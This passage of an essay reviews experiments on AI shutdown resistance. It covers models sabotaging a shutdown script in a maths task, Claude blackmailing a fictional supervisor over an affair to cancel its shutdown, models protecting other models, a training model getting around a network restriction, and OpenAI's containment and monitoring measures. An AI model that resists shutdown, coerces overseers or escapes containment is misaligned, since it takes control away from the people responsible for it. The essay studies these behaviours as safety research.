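Thorstad points out that the task involved no serious harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But the third reason applies mainly to the versions with an added instruction. Without an added instruction, resistance was very common in the most capable models, which is not reassuring if developers can't anticipate every instruction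 a model will need.

### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown. If it looked through its files before making the request, they counted that as a failure.

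| Version of the task | Gemini's rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence, and that the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, with news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

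Compliance was 7 percent, but the measure was strict, and many of the failures were attempts to submit answers early or save work rather than sabotage.

The third version also made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling Gemini how to comply. The investigators had noticed that the model sometimes took no action because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore be due to the instructions on how to comply.

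The same clarified instructions removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. A one-week project hosted by BlueDot replicated the o4-mini result with 100 samples.

With no failures in 1,000 runs of this task, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. The limit is about 0.6 percent for 500 runs and about 3 percent for 100. These results are strong evidence against a powerful drive to resist under these instructions, but weaker evidence against rare failures, since a rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 3,000 cases in a million shutdowns.

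Gemini's written reasoning may also complicate the results. When the model had no warning and failed to comply, 33 percent of its reasoning transcripts included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. In the few failures that remained after a warning, the figure was 89 percent. A model may behave differently when its reasoning treats the notice as a possible trick than when it treats the shutdown as real, which could affect both the reassuring and the worrying results.

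### A drive to finish the task

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models resisted shutdown because of ambiguous instructions, not a survival drive. They didn't rule out that the models had some preference for staying on, but argued that the behaviour varied too much with the wording for this task to reveal one. They also didn't claim that their own wording would work everywhere. They considered the results better evidence of accident risk than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

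A member of the Palisade team replied online that the two groups largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive, and also thought the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks. But giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. Palisade's clarified prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind investigators tried them in their own version of the task.

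The Palisade researcher thought a broader problem mattered more. With enough searching, people can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it, so it matters how hard the experimenters looked. Palisade found the resistance on roughly its second attempt, which suggests the behaviour wasn't very rare. Even so, the researcher thought nobody understood well enough why models resist in some cases and comply in others.

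Thornley's theorems could apply to this behaviour even if the model has no survival drive. The coffee robot has no such drive either, and a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt its maths problems is fairly similar. One reader of the DeepMind post made this objection, arguing that the usual argument for resistance requires only that the model have a goal it would fail to achieve if switched off.

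One of the investigators replied that a model might resist shutdown for either of two reasons. It might infer that a shutdown would interfere with a goal in its instructions, or training might have given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever its instructions. He thought the maths task provided evidence only of the first, which would be much easier to manage because people could write constraints into the instructions and tell the model that these take priority. The reader doubted that the difference mattered so much, because a model that works out afresh in every conversation that staying on is useful could be about as dangerous as one with a constant tendency to preserve itself.

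The results support the investigator's view for this task, because a plain statement of priorities worked. But a rule about shutdown only forbids interference with shutdown, and the reader expected other unwanted behaviour to need other rules. Thornley's worry about generality is similar, but it concerns training rather than instructions. The investigator suggested a much broader rule, under which the model never does anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. Experimenters could test whether models follow this rule as reliably as a specific order about a shutdown script.

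### Experiments that could separate the explanations

There are at least three possible explanations for resistance in a task like this. The model may be confused about which instruction comes first, it may have a goal of finishing the task, or it may want to stay on for its own sake. They lead to different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | Confusion about instructions | Goal of finishing the task | Wanting to stay on |
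|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the work is finished | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance |
| A clear order puts shutdown first | No resistance | Depends on whether obeying matters more than the task | Depends on whether obeying matters more than staying on |
| The unfinished work matters more, but the wording is the same | Little change | More resistance | Little change |
| The goal comes from training, and the instructions set no task | No resistance | Resistance | Resistance |

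Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the first two changes. The result of the first is evidence against a strong desire to stay on, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. The result of the second is compatible with all three. For example, a model with a drive to finish its task, but a stronger drive to follow a clear order, would comply every time.

The third and fourth changes would be more useful. A reader of the DeepMind post proposed something like the fourth, in which researchers give a model a goal through further training and then test whether it resists shutdown when its instructions don't conflict. One of the investigators agreed that resistance would probably be stronger in that case. If it were, and if it also increased with the value of the unfinished work, the model's behaviour would look much more like the behaviour in the theorems.

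Another reader suggested that models trained on automatically scored tasks behave as though a hidden grader will score them at the end. This would be a goal learned in training, even though it looks like excessive attention to the current task. The suggestion can be tested: if it is right, telling the model that the scoring rule rewards accepting shutdown should remove the resistance.

To test the Third Theorem, experimenters would also have to make a model give something up to resist shutdown. They could let it avoid shutdown only by skipping several problems, and vary how many more it could solve by staying on. The DReST experiments included choices of this kind, but only as options in a prompt.

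Such experiments are easy to get wrong. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and hints in a model's environment can produce striking behaviour that is only an artefact of the set-up. It bases its advice on more than 20 test environments and notes that good ones can take a lot of time and effort to build.

### A threatened supervisor and protected colleagues

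Another experiment seems less like a mix-up over instructions. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad describes it, the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

This resembles Thornley's Prevent action more closely than the maths task does, because the model tried to change the decision of the person in control. But we can't tell from the result why the model wanted to avoid shutdown, and the emails gave it an obvious way to avoid it. Researchers could rerun the test with the affair but without the planned shutdown. If the threats stopped, the shutdown was probably the reason for them. Researchers could also tell the model that a successor would finish its work equally well. Concern for the work would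 be a poor explanation if the threats continued.

A University of California study reported by Fortune (2026) found that models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

The First Theorem doesn't predict this, because it concerns an agent's own shutdown button. An agent might protect another agent because the other is useful for its task, and experimenters could test this by making the other agent useless. If the cause is instead an aversion to harm, a disposition that people want in most situations would be making shutdown harder. Training a model not to protect itself might then not stop it from protecting others.

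All of these experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they give no rate of shutdown resistance for either model. Because the behaviour is so sensitive to the model and the wording, the rates for these two models could be higher or lower than the older figures.

### What developers now rely on

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning combine training for aligned behaviour with containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI doesn't claim that training alone makes its most capable models safe. The guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments, and hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are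 being tested, with limits beyond which work must stop. Test recognition is relevant to shutdown experiments too, given Gemini's suspicions about the maths task.

The guidelines mention safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case that relied on a trained aversion to resisting shutdown would have to address Thornley's questions about how general and how strong that aversion is.

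OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the containment by having its strongest models try to break out. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI has also built a way to stop models that doesn't depend on their cooperation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report in Chinese on the November post, describes the Control Room, a system that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI placed it in the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research tasks don't need their own shutdown mechanisms. This design is closer to Carey's proposal for a separate module that can override the rest of the system than to the 2015 ideal of an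 agent with no reason to resist.

A control of this kind doesn't depend on the model's preferences, as long as the model can't act beyond the control's reach. It wouldn't stop a program that the model had already started on somebody else's computer. This danger isn't entirely hypothetical, because on September 20 a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

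OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As a model gains wider access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. Trained dispositions therefore matter more in deployment, when the model is most likely to meet situations its training didn't cover.
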